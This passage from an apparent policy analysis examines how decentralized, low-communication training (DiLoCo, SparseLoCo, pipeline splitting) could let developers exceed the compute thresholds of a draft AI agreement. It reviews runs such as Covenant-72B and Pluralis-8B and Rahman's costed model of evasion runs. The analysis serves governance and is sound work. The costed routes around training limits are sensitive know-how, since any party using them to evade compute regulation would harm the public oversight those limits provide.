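Here Δ is the node's difference from the current round, e is the leftover from earlier rounds, and β sets how much of that leftover the node keeps. Top-k selects the k largest values in u, and Q rounds them to a few bits. The node sends s and stores the remainder, e′, for the next round. A parameter that needs a small change in the same direction every round will build up a leftover large enough to send. The method delays many small changes, and in Covenant-72B, where β was 0.95, each node also discarded 5% of its leftover every round. The node must also store a set of leftovers as large as the model itself.

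Researchers are still improving this family of methods. *SPICE* (November 2026) applies error feedback to "gossip" training, in which each node exchanges data with only some of its peers. When bandwidth was tight, sending fewer values to more peers produced better models than sending more values to fewer peers. It also limited the loss of quality as the number of model copies grew.

### The 5,000-year example, reworked

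Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that their updates were more than 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones. The baseline for that figure is 32-bit numbers, as their settings show. SparseLoCo cuts the update into chunks of 4,096 values and sends 64 from each. A value takes 2 bits, and its position in the chunk takes another 12:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

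Measured against 16-bit numbers, which many developers already use, the same updates are only about 73 times smaller. The figure applies to a single exchange and leaves out the saving from exchanging less often. Epoch AI's example also starts from 32-bit numbers, so the two can be combined. With H = 100 and compression of roughly 150-fold, the communication takes:

(235,000 × 8.3 days) ÷ (100 × 150) ≈ 130 days

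With compression, each exchange lasts about 80 minutes instead of eight days, and the run needs about 2,350 exchanges. Starting from 16-bit numbers gives the same 80 minutes, because the uncompressed exchange is half as long and the compression factor is half as large.

The result shows that slow links no longer rule out such a run, but it is optimistic. With H = 30, the value Covenant-72B used, the total would rise to more than a year. The estimate also assumes that each node downloads no more than it uploads, whereas each peer in Covenant-72B downloaded the updates of all the others, so its downloads grew with the size of the network. The parameters alone would fill 1,342 gigabytes at two bytes each. The largest unregistered cluster, sixteen H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so it could not hold a full copy of the model on its chips, and training needs more memory than that.

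A run at the Strict Threshold is easier. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would need three hours to send a 16-bit update over a 100-megabit connection. SparseLoCo would shrink the update to about 1.9 gigabytes, which would take two and a half minutes to send. Limited bandwidth alone would therefore do little to prevent a run at the Strict Threshold.

### From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B

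Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 was the first model of its size trained across several continents. According to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024), up to eight data centers in North America, Europe and Asia trained the 10-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At its peak, the run used 14 nodes of eight H100s each. Each node was half the draft agreement's cluster limit, but the run's total compute was about six times the Monitored Threshold.

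INTELLECT-1 combined DiLoCo, synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100), with 8-bit updates. According to the technical report, this cut communication 400-fold, with a factor of 100 from synchronizing less often and a factor of 4 from using 8 bits instead of 32. Counted the same way, Covenant-72B cut communication about 4,400-fold. INTELLECT-1's developers said communication still took 2 to 10% of training time, but the share was higher at the largest configuration, where Lidin and colleagues cite about 8.3 minutes of synchronization for every 38 minutes of computing, or 18% of the total.

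The finished model, INTELLECT-1, was mediocre. It correctly answered 32.7% of the questions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained with about 40% more computation, scored 41.7%. On an overall index of ability, Epoch AI placed INTELLECT-1 near a small Qwen model from around the same time that was trained with a similar amount of computation.

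Epoch AI also estimated that the same connections could have supported a model eight times as large with better compression, using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the values. A model that size would need about eight times as much data, so the run could use about 64 times the computation, or almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well over the Strict Threshold, but the estimate considers only whether the connections could support such a run, not whether the chips could.

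Covenant-72B's developers began training it on September 12, 2025, with a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens, according to Templar's *checkpoint one*. They published the finished model in March 2026, after training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of about 17 in each round.

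Because anyone could join, the developers had to guard against useless or malicious updates. A program called Gauntlet tested a sample of the updates to see whether each one improved the model's predictions, and it chose which to include. Participants exchanged the updates through a commercial cloud storage service. Although many independent parties supplied the chips, the run therefore still had central parts that an authority could have shut down.

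Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were working 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report these times for connections with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits per second and download speeds of at most 500. These figures are not quite consistent, because a compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Either the connections were faster than the stated limit or each participant used several at once.

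The model's scores are close to those of two models of similar size from single data centers, LLM360's K2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training computation (6 × N × D) | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
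| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training data has improved since. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe. The comparison shows that a decentralized run can produce a working model of this size, but not how much better the same computation would have done at one site. After further training as a chat assistant, Covenant-72B beat K2's chat version on competition mathematics (26.3% against 19.1%) but did worse on grade-school word problems (63.9% against 79.0%). *ImportAI 449* (2026) described Covenant-72B as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

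Not every training run at this scale went well. Lidin and colleagues also tested a checkpoint of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research's Psyche network trained over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing, although it was trained with almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1. It also used a different low-communication method and a different mixture of data, so the slow links may not have caused the poor score.

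### Splitting the layers across nodes

Every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, because each participant held a full copy of the model. At NVIDIA's published speeds, eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, so under the draft agreement each participant would have had to register. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that such a machine rents for about $50 an hour and argues that this excludes nearly everyone. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, builds a rival system that splits the model among participants instead.

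In pipeline splitting, each node holds only a few consecutive layers of the model. The first node processes some text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the node with the next layers. The last node measures the error, and the corrections travel back along the same route. Several nodes can hold the same layers, so if one fails, another can take over its work. No node needs enough memory for the whole model, but data has to cross the internet many times within each training step.

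This is less of a problem for larger models. As a model's layers get wider, the activations grow in proportion to the width but the computation grows with the square of the width, so each node does more computation for every bit it sends. In 2024 Long, the founder of Pluralis, pointed to a 1.3-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained this way over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed. Since then, developers have learned to compress the activations as well.

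Pluralis used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors trained it on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, mostly with consumer graphics cards on internet connections. Pluralis split the model into seven stages and shrank the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Nodes holding the same layers averaged a small part of their parameters every 20 steps. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

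Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a single-site system of H100s. The final error was only slightly higher than in a reference run at one site. In tests on a smaller model, training tolerated tenfold differences in speed between nodes, but quality fell when fewer than about 85% of them took part in the averaging.

Training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, so a crowd with mostly consumer hardware has trained a model above the Monitored Threshold. At the same pace, the network would have needed more than four years to reach the Strict Threshold. It also relied on its operator, Pluralis, which controlled who could join and whose own well-connected nodes did all the averaging.

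Macrocosmos's Orion-100B, also from 2026, has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained in a much smaller run. Its 100 billion parameters were split into 16 stages, with three copies of each stage, on 48 older A100 chips in five American data centers. Compression cut each transfer between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of equivalent hardware at one site. Macrocosmos stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used only about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, far too little to make a capable model, so it provides evidence about training speed but not about the quality of a fully trained model.

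| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Nodes | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14, each with 8 H100s | Below Llama 2 7B on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | About 17 at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | Near K2 and Llama 2 70B |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 over the run, mostly consumer cards | Slightly behind a single-site reference |
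| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48, each with one A100 | Stopped too early to judge |

Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest of these runs by computation at the end of 2026. The project that followed it on the same part of the Bittensor network has released a smaller, 10-billion-parameter model, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*. That model came from a contest in which participants took turns improving the best model so far, which is closer to combining separate runs than to distributing a single run.

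### Failed and mixed hardware

Google DeepMind has adapted DiLoCo to deal with broken and mismatched chips. In ordinary training, one failed chip can halt all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) divides the chips into independent groups called learners. Each learner trains without pausing and sends fragments of its model to a central synchronizer in the background. Once a minimum number of learners have sent a given fragment, the synchronizer waits briefly for slower learners if there is time, then merges the versions it has received. A learner that drops out picks up the current model when it returns.

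Learners work at different speeds, so the synchronizer gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Tokens and steps are the amounts the learner has processed since it last received that fragment. A learner counts for more if it has processed more text, and for still more if it did so in fewer, larger steps.

The team simulated failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each breaking down about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work. With ordinary training, the figure was 58%, even when training could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text benchmarks (69.8 against 69.7).

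The team also combined two generations of Google's own chips in one run. The chips' speeds naturally differed by 18%, and the team added artificial differences. The model scored 55.3 on the text tests, compared with 54.4 when the synchronizer waited for every learner. The score fell to 51.4 without the grace period. In 2024 Dean Ball was unsure whether developers could split a run between different kinds of chips. These results suggest that they can, at least when one company controls all the hardware.

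In a larger test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that the links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is much faster than a home connection but far below the draft agreement's limit of 25 gigabits per second. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. Average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for the ordinary method. The method uses a central synchronizer, so it is distributed rather than decentralized training.

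### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow links

All of these runs were pretraining, in which nodes must repeatedly merge changes to billions of parameters. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating attempts at a task, which a program then scores. A node that only generates attempts sends back text instead of gradients, and even a 10,000-token attempt takes up only tens of kilobytes. A smaller group of well-connected chips can use the scores to update the model.

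The generating nodes have to download each new version of the model, which is about 64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. They don't have to stop work to do so. Epoch AI explains that developers often let nodes keep generating with a version two to five steps out of date while they download a newer one. Kryś and colleagues also consider post-training particularly well suited to scattered hardware. This makes the draft agreement's separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, easier to evade with scattered hardware than its limit on pretraining.

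Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which started from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 nodes generated attempts, and together they used about four times as much computation as the nodes that did the training. The system worked, but Kryś and colleagues point to later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than QwQ-32B. They could not tell whether the cause was the decentralized training or a wider problem with reinforcement learning methods at the time.

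## What is lost as a run is spread over more small nodes

Low-communication training makes a run over slow connections possible, but the same amount of computation produces a worse model, and the shortfall grows with the number of nodes. A developer can compensate with more chips or more time, and the amount needed determines whether spreading out a run is a cheap way around a threshold or a ruinously expensive one. Google researchers measured the shortfall on small models in 2025, and other groups have since tested many more nodes. Rahman used the early measurements to estimate what forbidden runs of various sizes would cost.

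### The scaling-law experiments

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict the result of a large one. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) fit scaling laws for DiLoCo in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo on one, two, four and eight replicas. A replica is one copy of the model, and in the simplest arrangement each node trains one. They trained every version of a model on 20 tokens per parameter and synchronized the replicas every 30 steps. For each combination, they tried many batch sizes and step sizes and kept the best result, so that a badly tuned run would not distort the comparison.

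The comparison uses loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. Perplexity, used earlier, is the same measure on another scale, and a loss of 2.71 corresponds to a perplexity of 15. The table gives the change in loss relative to ordinary training, so a positive number means a worse model.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
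| 180 million | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Loss rose with the number of replicas at every model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with two or more replicas, the increase over ordinary training was smaller for larger models. DiLoCo with a single replica beat ordinary training, because its occasional outer step helps even when there are no other replicas to average. With two replicas, the larger models did no worse than with ordinary training.

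For the models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, the team used the settings its scaling laws predicted instead of searching for the best ones. With four replicas, the penalty was 0.3% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.2% at 4 billion and 0.3% at 10 billion. The penalty may therefore have stopped shrinking as models get larger, although imperfect settings could also explain these figures.

### What a percentage of loss costs in computation

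Loss falls slowly as models grow, so a small percentage of it is worth a lot of computation. Charles and colleagues summarized their results in one formula:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or about 1.024. To undo that increase, the developer needs a model about 1.28 times as large. A larger model also needs proportionally more tokens, so the computation grows by a factor of 1.28 squared, or about 1.6.

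Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 1.5 from the same experiments. It "naively" extended the trend to 10,000 nodes and calculated that such a run would need about six times the computation of a single-site run. That figure follows if every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by 1.5. The formula above would give nearly nine times. By either estimate, a developer with 10,000 nodes could make up for the loss by training for longer or adding hardware, as Epoch AI pointed out.

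Both estimates average over models of very different sizes. By the same conversion, training with eight replicas takes about 2.2 times the computation for the 35-million-parameter model, but only about 1.3 times for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. Models at the Strict Threshold would be dozens of times larger still. If the trend continued that far, spreading a run over eight nodes would add very little computation.

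### Beyond sixteen replicas

The formula also implies that each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by the same 0.8%, but Charles and colleagues had no data beyond eight replicas. Later experiments on small models show that the penalty per doubling grows as replicas are added. In *LACCO* (2026), going from two replicas to 16 raised the loss of a 134-million-parameter model by 6.9%, where the formula predicts 2.4%.

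In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. Doubling from eight replicas to 16 raised the loss by 1.9%, and doubling from 64 to 128 raised it by 5.0%. At 128 replicas, the loss was 16.5% higher than with ordinary training.

In their tests, a 512-million-parameter model trained with standard DiLoCo on 64 replicas reached a loss of 2.863. Ordinary training brought the 178-million-parameter model to nearly the same loss, 2.881, with about an eighth of the computation. Spreading the larger run over 64 replicas therefore wasted more than four fifths of its computation. Epoch AI's rule of thumb would have predicted that a little over half would be wasted.

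The problem is probably less severe for large models than for these small ones. The replicas split each batch, and in the 128-replica run each received only about 4,000 tokens per step. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 63 million tokens, so even 600 replicas would have received about 100,000 each.

*How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) also found that much of the penalty comes from the optimizer. It tested replicas that synchronized after every step, which gave them no time to drift apart. With 64 replicas and AdamW, the usual optimizer, this removed only about a sixth of the penalty. The rest arises because AdamW rescales each replica's gradient before the replicas average their results. When each replica sees little data, its gradient is noisy, and averaging the rescaled gradients differs from rescaling their average. Synchronizing more often therefore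 leaves most of the penalty in place unless the nodes exchange gradients before applying the optimizer, as in ordinary training.

A better optimizer helps much more. At 512 million parameters and 96 replicas, Belilovsky and colleagues found that AdamW's loss rose 12% above its single-site result. With a variant of the SPlus optimizer, which evens out the noise in different directions before the averaging, the rise was 2.1%. That 2.1% makes the method look slightly better than it is, because SPlus starts from a weaker single-site result than its best rival. The best 96-replica model still had a loss 3.9% higher than the best single-site model, a gap equivalent to somewhat more than a doubling of the computation, but it almost matched AdamW's single-site result.

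Horoi and colleagues made a similar gain by reducing the influence of the few directions that dominate the average of the replicas' updates. The penalty at 128 replicas fell from 16.5% to 9.7%.

In *MuLoCo*, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on larger models. They replaced AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, and trained a 15-billion-parameter model on 305 billion tokens, using about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The result with 16 replicas was nearly as good as with one. No published experiment has trained a model of that size with dozens or hundreds of replicas.

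### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman turned measurements like these into a model of a whole illegal run. The model starts with the operations that the chips perform and multiplies them by two fractions:

effective compute = operations performed × η × χ

The first fraction, η, is the share of the work that remains useful when a run is spread over many nodes. Multiplying the operations performed by η gives the local-equivalent compute, the FLOP that a single-site run would need to train the same model equally well. The second fraction, χ, discounts this figure when the model is too small for the amount of training it gets. Applying this discount gives the effective compute, the FLOP that a single-site run of a well-proportioned model would need to match the result.

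Rahman divides η into four factors:

η = interval × compression × divergence × splitting

The interval factor accounts for infrequent synchronization, which leaves each replica working from an increasingly outdated version of the shared model between exchanges. Rahman sets the factor at 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α is smaller for larger models. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so synchronizing every 50 steps gives a factor of about 0.91. In the runs he considers, the loss is between 2% and 10%.

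Even less is lost through compression. Rahman's factor for 150-fold compression of updates is 0.99, based on the results of Covenant-72B. His simulator originally assumed 16-fold compression, and he raised the figure after that run.

Divergence between replicas causes most of the loss, with a factor that ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. Rahman compares this to two replicas going down parallel valleys, where the average of their positions may be on the hill between them. He assumes, following Charles and colleagues, that the penalty shrinks as models grow.

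The splitting factor is 1 when every node holds a complete model. It falls below 1 when nodes divide the model's layers among themselves, because compressing the activations they exchange adds small errors. With eight groups of layers and cautious assumptions, it is 0.56.

### Why a small model wastes training

The deduction χ comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a 2022 model from DeepMind:

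L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that E is a floor that no amount of computation can get below. The second term shrinks only when the model grows, and the third only when the training data grows. For a fixed amount of computation, the best result comes from balancing the two at roughly 20 to 25 tokens per parameter.

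An evader with small nodes can't keep to that proportion, because a node's memory limits the size of the model. The evader can use extra computation only by training the same small model on more text, which keeps shrinking the third term but doesn't change the second. Rahman calls such a model overtrained. His run aimed at 10^25 FLOP has about seven times the ideal number of tokens per parameter, and his run aimed at 10^26 FLOP has 51 times the ideal number.

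Companies deliberately overtrain some models, because a smaller model is cheaper to use afterwards. Rahman therefore considers χ too harsh for modest overtraining, but a factor of 51 is not modest.

The chips in the 10^25 run perform about 2.75 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by η = 0.37 gives the single-site equivalent, about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Multiplying that by χ = 0.625 gives the effective compute, about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a quarter of the operations performed.

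### What the money buys

Rahman's simulator searched for the cheapest hardware that would reach each target within about two years over 100-megabit-per-second connections, with no node exceeding the draft agreement's cluster limit. The targets are in local-equivalent compute, which is divided by η to get the number of operations performed.

| Target | Hardware cost | Operations performed | η | χ | Effective compute |
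|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Strict Threshold) | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 2.8 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | $441 million | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The costs cover chips, servers and networking, but not electricity, buildings or staff.

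A single node almost reaches the Strict Threshold in two years, so the cheapest run uses only two nodes. That run loses little to distribution and trains a model of nearly the right size. Another run in Rahman's analysis, meant to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, costs $6.3 million and has an effective compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

After that, the returns fall quickly. The 10^26 run costs about 600 times as much as the DeepSeek-V3 run but has only about six times its effective compute.

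A run loses a larger share of its computation to distribution when it is spread over more nodes. The two-node run loses 20%, the DeepSeek-V3 run, with seven nodes, loses 40%, and the Llama-scale run, with 625 nodes, loses 85% before any deduction for overtraining.

Slower connections also raise the cost. For the 10^25 target, Rahman puts the hardware at $13 million with links of one gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits, $119 million at 30 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. The cost at average American home speeds is also $31 million. Network delays make no real difference, because each transfer takes far longer than the signal's travel time.

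### The claim to match frontier models

Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models above every existing or proposed threshold and "as capable as current frontier models". His figures support the claim about thresholds better than the claim about capability.

The most expensive run in the table has an effective compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and is about a third of its estimate for GPT-5, the most demanding model in Rahman's comparison. The $441 million run matches the computation behind Llama 3.1-405B in local-equivalent terms, but its effective compute is only about a third of what Meta used. Llama's figure needs little correction because Meta trained it on about 39 tokens per parameter, fairly close to the ideal.

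A model with GPT-4's effective compute would still be better than GPT-4 if its developers used today's data and methods. But other developers have those methods too, so this doesn't close the gap with the frontier.

Rahman's figures may also understate what an evader could achieve, because the simulator minimized the cost of reaching a local-equivalent target rather than finding the best model at each price. An evader who cared about quality could choose a larger model and split it between nodes. One of Rahman's runs for very slow connections does this with a 310-billion-parameter model. It reaches 10^25 FLOP, 95% of which is effective compute, but the hardware costs $2.8 billion on such slow links.

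### How far to trust the estimates

Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. He then applied them to models with 91 billion to 250 billion parameters, and to as many as 250 times more replicas. He says he generally chose pessimistic values where he had to extrapolate beyond the experiments. This seems right for small numbers of nodes, since his model deducts a fifth for two nodes, where Charles and colleagues found no loss in their larger models. His model is also more pessimistic than Epoch AI's rule. Epoch AI expected to need six times the computation at 10,000 nodes, while Rahman's Llama-scale run needs more than six times with 625.

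For large runs, it is less clear whether the estimated penalty is too high or too low. Larger models and newer optimizers should reduce the penalty, but the small-model experiments suggest that it grows at an increasing rate as replicas are added. Rahman's 10^26 run also depends on the assumption, which now looks doubtful, that frequent synchronization prevents most of the divergence. The run uses several thousand nodes, yet it loses a smaller share to distribution than the Llama-scale run, apparently because its nodes synchronize every three steps instead of every 19. Belilovsky and colleagues found that, with AdamW at least, most of the penalty remains even when replicas synchronize after every step.

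Splitting layers is another weak point. With cautious values for that factor, Rahman found that the effective compute of a 2,000-node run fell by 49%. The Chinchilla formula adds uncertainty in both directions, because DeepMind fitted it to runs of at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The supply of text is a more serious problem for the largest runs. Rahman assumes that the evader never runs out of fresh data, which he acknowledges is generous. He says runs at the upper end need tens of trillions of tokens, but his figures imply more. Dividing the operations performed by six times the number of parameters gives about 3 trillion tokens for the 10^24 run, 29 trillion for the 10^25 run, 166 trillion for the Llama-scale run and 235 trillion for the 10^26 run. Thérien and colleagues put the largest existing runs at 10 to 40 trillion tokens, and cite an estimate of 300 trillion for all the available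 data.

An evader could train on the same text repeatedly, but *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* describes a limit on how much repetition can help. The effective compute of the two largest runs is therefore probably lower than the table shows. The 10^24 run would have enough text without repetition, and the 10^25 run would need about as much as the largest runs already use.

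### Why two years

Rahman's time limit comes from an argument that Epoch AI published in 2022. While chips, methods and budgets improve, a very long run is a mistake, because a rival who starts later with better resources will finish first. The longest run worth starting lasts:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, of efficiency from better software, and of spending. For continuous growth, each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. At present, those multiples are about 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which gives:

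T = 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38 years, or about four and a half months

Under the draft agreement, Rahman assumes that hardware improves by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%:

T = 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) ≈ 2 years

He uses the more exact 740 days. The estimate depends mostly on the 50% figure, which is based on the assumption that the agreement's restrictions on research only partly work. If they stopped all software progress, the same formula would give a run of about 11 years. A stricter agreement therefore gives evaders more reason to train for longer, although a longer run also gives inspectors and informants more time to discover it.

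Rahman's claim that even six-month runs would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins is true of his larger networks measured against the Strict Threshold, but not of the cheapest one. By simple proportion, the $1.6 million hardware would perform only about 4 × 10^23 operations in six months, too few to exceed that threshold. The $6.3 million hardware would exceed it, with about 1.4 × 10^24. The shorter time matters much more for the 10^25 target. In six months, the $441 million network would reach a local-equivalent compute of about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the $31 million network would reach in two years.

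### Which thresholds are within reach

The Strict Threshold looks easy to exceed. A run of that size needs only a few nodes, which is within the range of replica counts that researchers have tested, and Covenant-72B has already reached about half the threshold. The run needs an ordinary amount of data and costs a few million dollars, even if the evader is in a hurry. Errors in Rahman's model large enough to invalidate the 10^26 estimate would barely affect the estimate for this threshold.

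Whether a run crosses a higher threshold depends on what the rule counts. Laws written in FLOP generally count all operations, including wasted ones, so Rahman's $31 million run is well above 10^25. His $441 million run is above 10^26, though it costs a fraction of the $3.8 billion he gives for evading SB 53. Both runs would formally violate those limits, but their models would be much weaker than one would expect from the operation counts.

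Training a model to an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP is harder. In Rahman's analysis, it takes hundreds of millions of dollars, hundreds of nodes and more text than anyone is known to have used, though better optimizers and a larger model split across nodes could lower the cost. None of the runs he analyzes comes near an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP.

That helps the draft agreement only a little, because a $31 million run that falls short of 10^25 would still produce a model with more than six times the effective compute that the Strict Threshold allows, and about twice that of DeepSeek-V3.

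## Who could gather enough chips

Sixteen H100s could finish a training run at the Strict Threshold in two years at the speed the draft agreement assumes. Rahman's two-node run uses at most 32 H100-equivalents, and his 625-node, Llama-scale run uses at most 10,000.

Actual projects get less work out of each chip. Marin, an academic project that develops its models in public, began training a 535-billion-parameter model in August 2026 on computing power donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the Strict Threshold, over three months on 11 racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the run uses 792 chips, equivalent to roughly 1,800 H100s. An evader that got as much work out of each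 chip as Marin would need about 80 H100-equivalents, instead of 16, to reach the Strict Threshold in two years. An evader would therefore need roughly 30 to 100 H100-equivalents.

Open networks, companies acting in secret, and states might each try to gather enough chips. They would get their chips from different places, and a ban would hinder some much more than others.

### How large open networks could grow

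Epoch AI published the main forecast for open networks in December 2025. At that time, the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the computation used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while the leading companies' runs were growing about 5-fold a year. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years.

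To judge whether the growth could last, Epoch AI looked at how much hardware other networks have attracted. Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A network that fast could train for 100 days and reach:

(2.43 × 10^18) × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about the size of the run behind GPT-4. Bitcoin pays its contributors, who have built about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, which could carry out a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for a leading model in 2025.

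From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that the fast growth could last another three to six years. Three to six years looks too long, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years. The networks would then reach their maximum size well before the five and a half years they need to catch up, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that they are unlikely to match the leading companies this decade.

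The growth has slowed. Consilience, one of the largest runs when Epoch AI wrote, had used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of nearly 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, but the largest known run is still Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10^23. A single year with so few runs is weak evidence about the trend, but the slowdown does count against Brukhman's claim that these networks are closing the gap faster than the United States or China.

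Of the two largest networks of 2026, one had too few contributors and the other had more applicants than it could use. Lidin and colleagues required each contributor to Covenant-72B to have eight B200 chips. They often could not fill all 20 places in a round and had to lengthen the training schedule as a result. For the Pluralis run, Avraham and colleagues required only a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a good internet connection. They admitted at most 60 contributors at a time and reached that limit within two days. Over the whole run, 612 different clients asked to join, and 404 of them never got in.

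The owners of small machines are plentiful, but their machines are slow. The Pluralis network performed 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days by its own measurement, or about 9 × 10^15 per second. Covenant-72B's settings imply that 20 contributors trained on about 186,000 tokens a second, which for a model of that size is about 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second. (Epoch AI gave a figure ten times higher for the same network, which does not fit those settings.)

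### What a ban would change for them

A network can be far behind the leading companies and still exceed a fixed limit. Covenant-72B came within about a factor of two of the Strict Threshold, and with its full 20 contributors, the same network would reach the threshold in about five months. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak would need five days, although protein simulations are easier to split among home computers than training is. Open networks could exceed the limit within months if they could keep operating as they do now.

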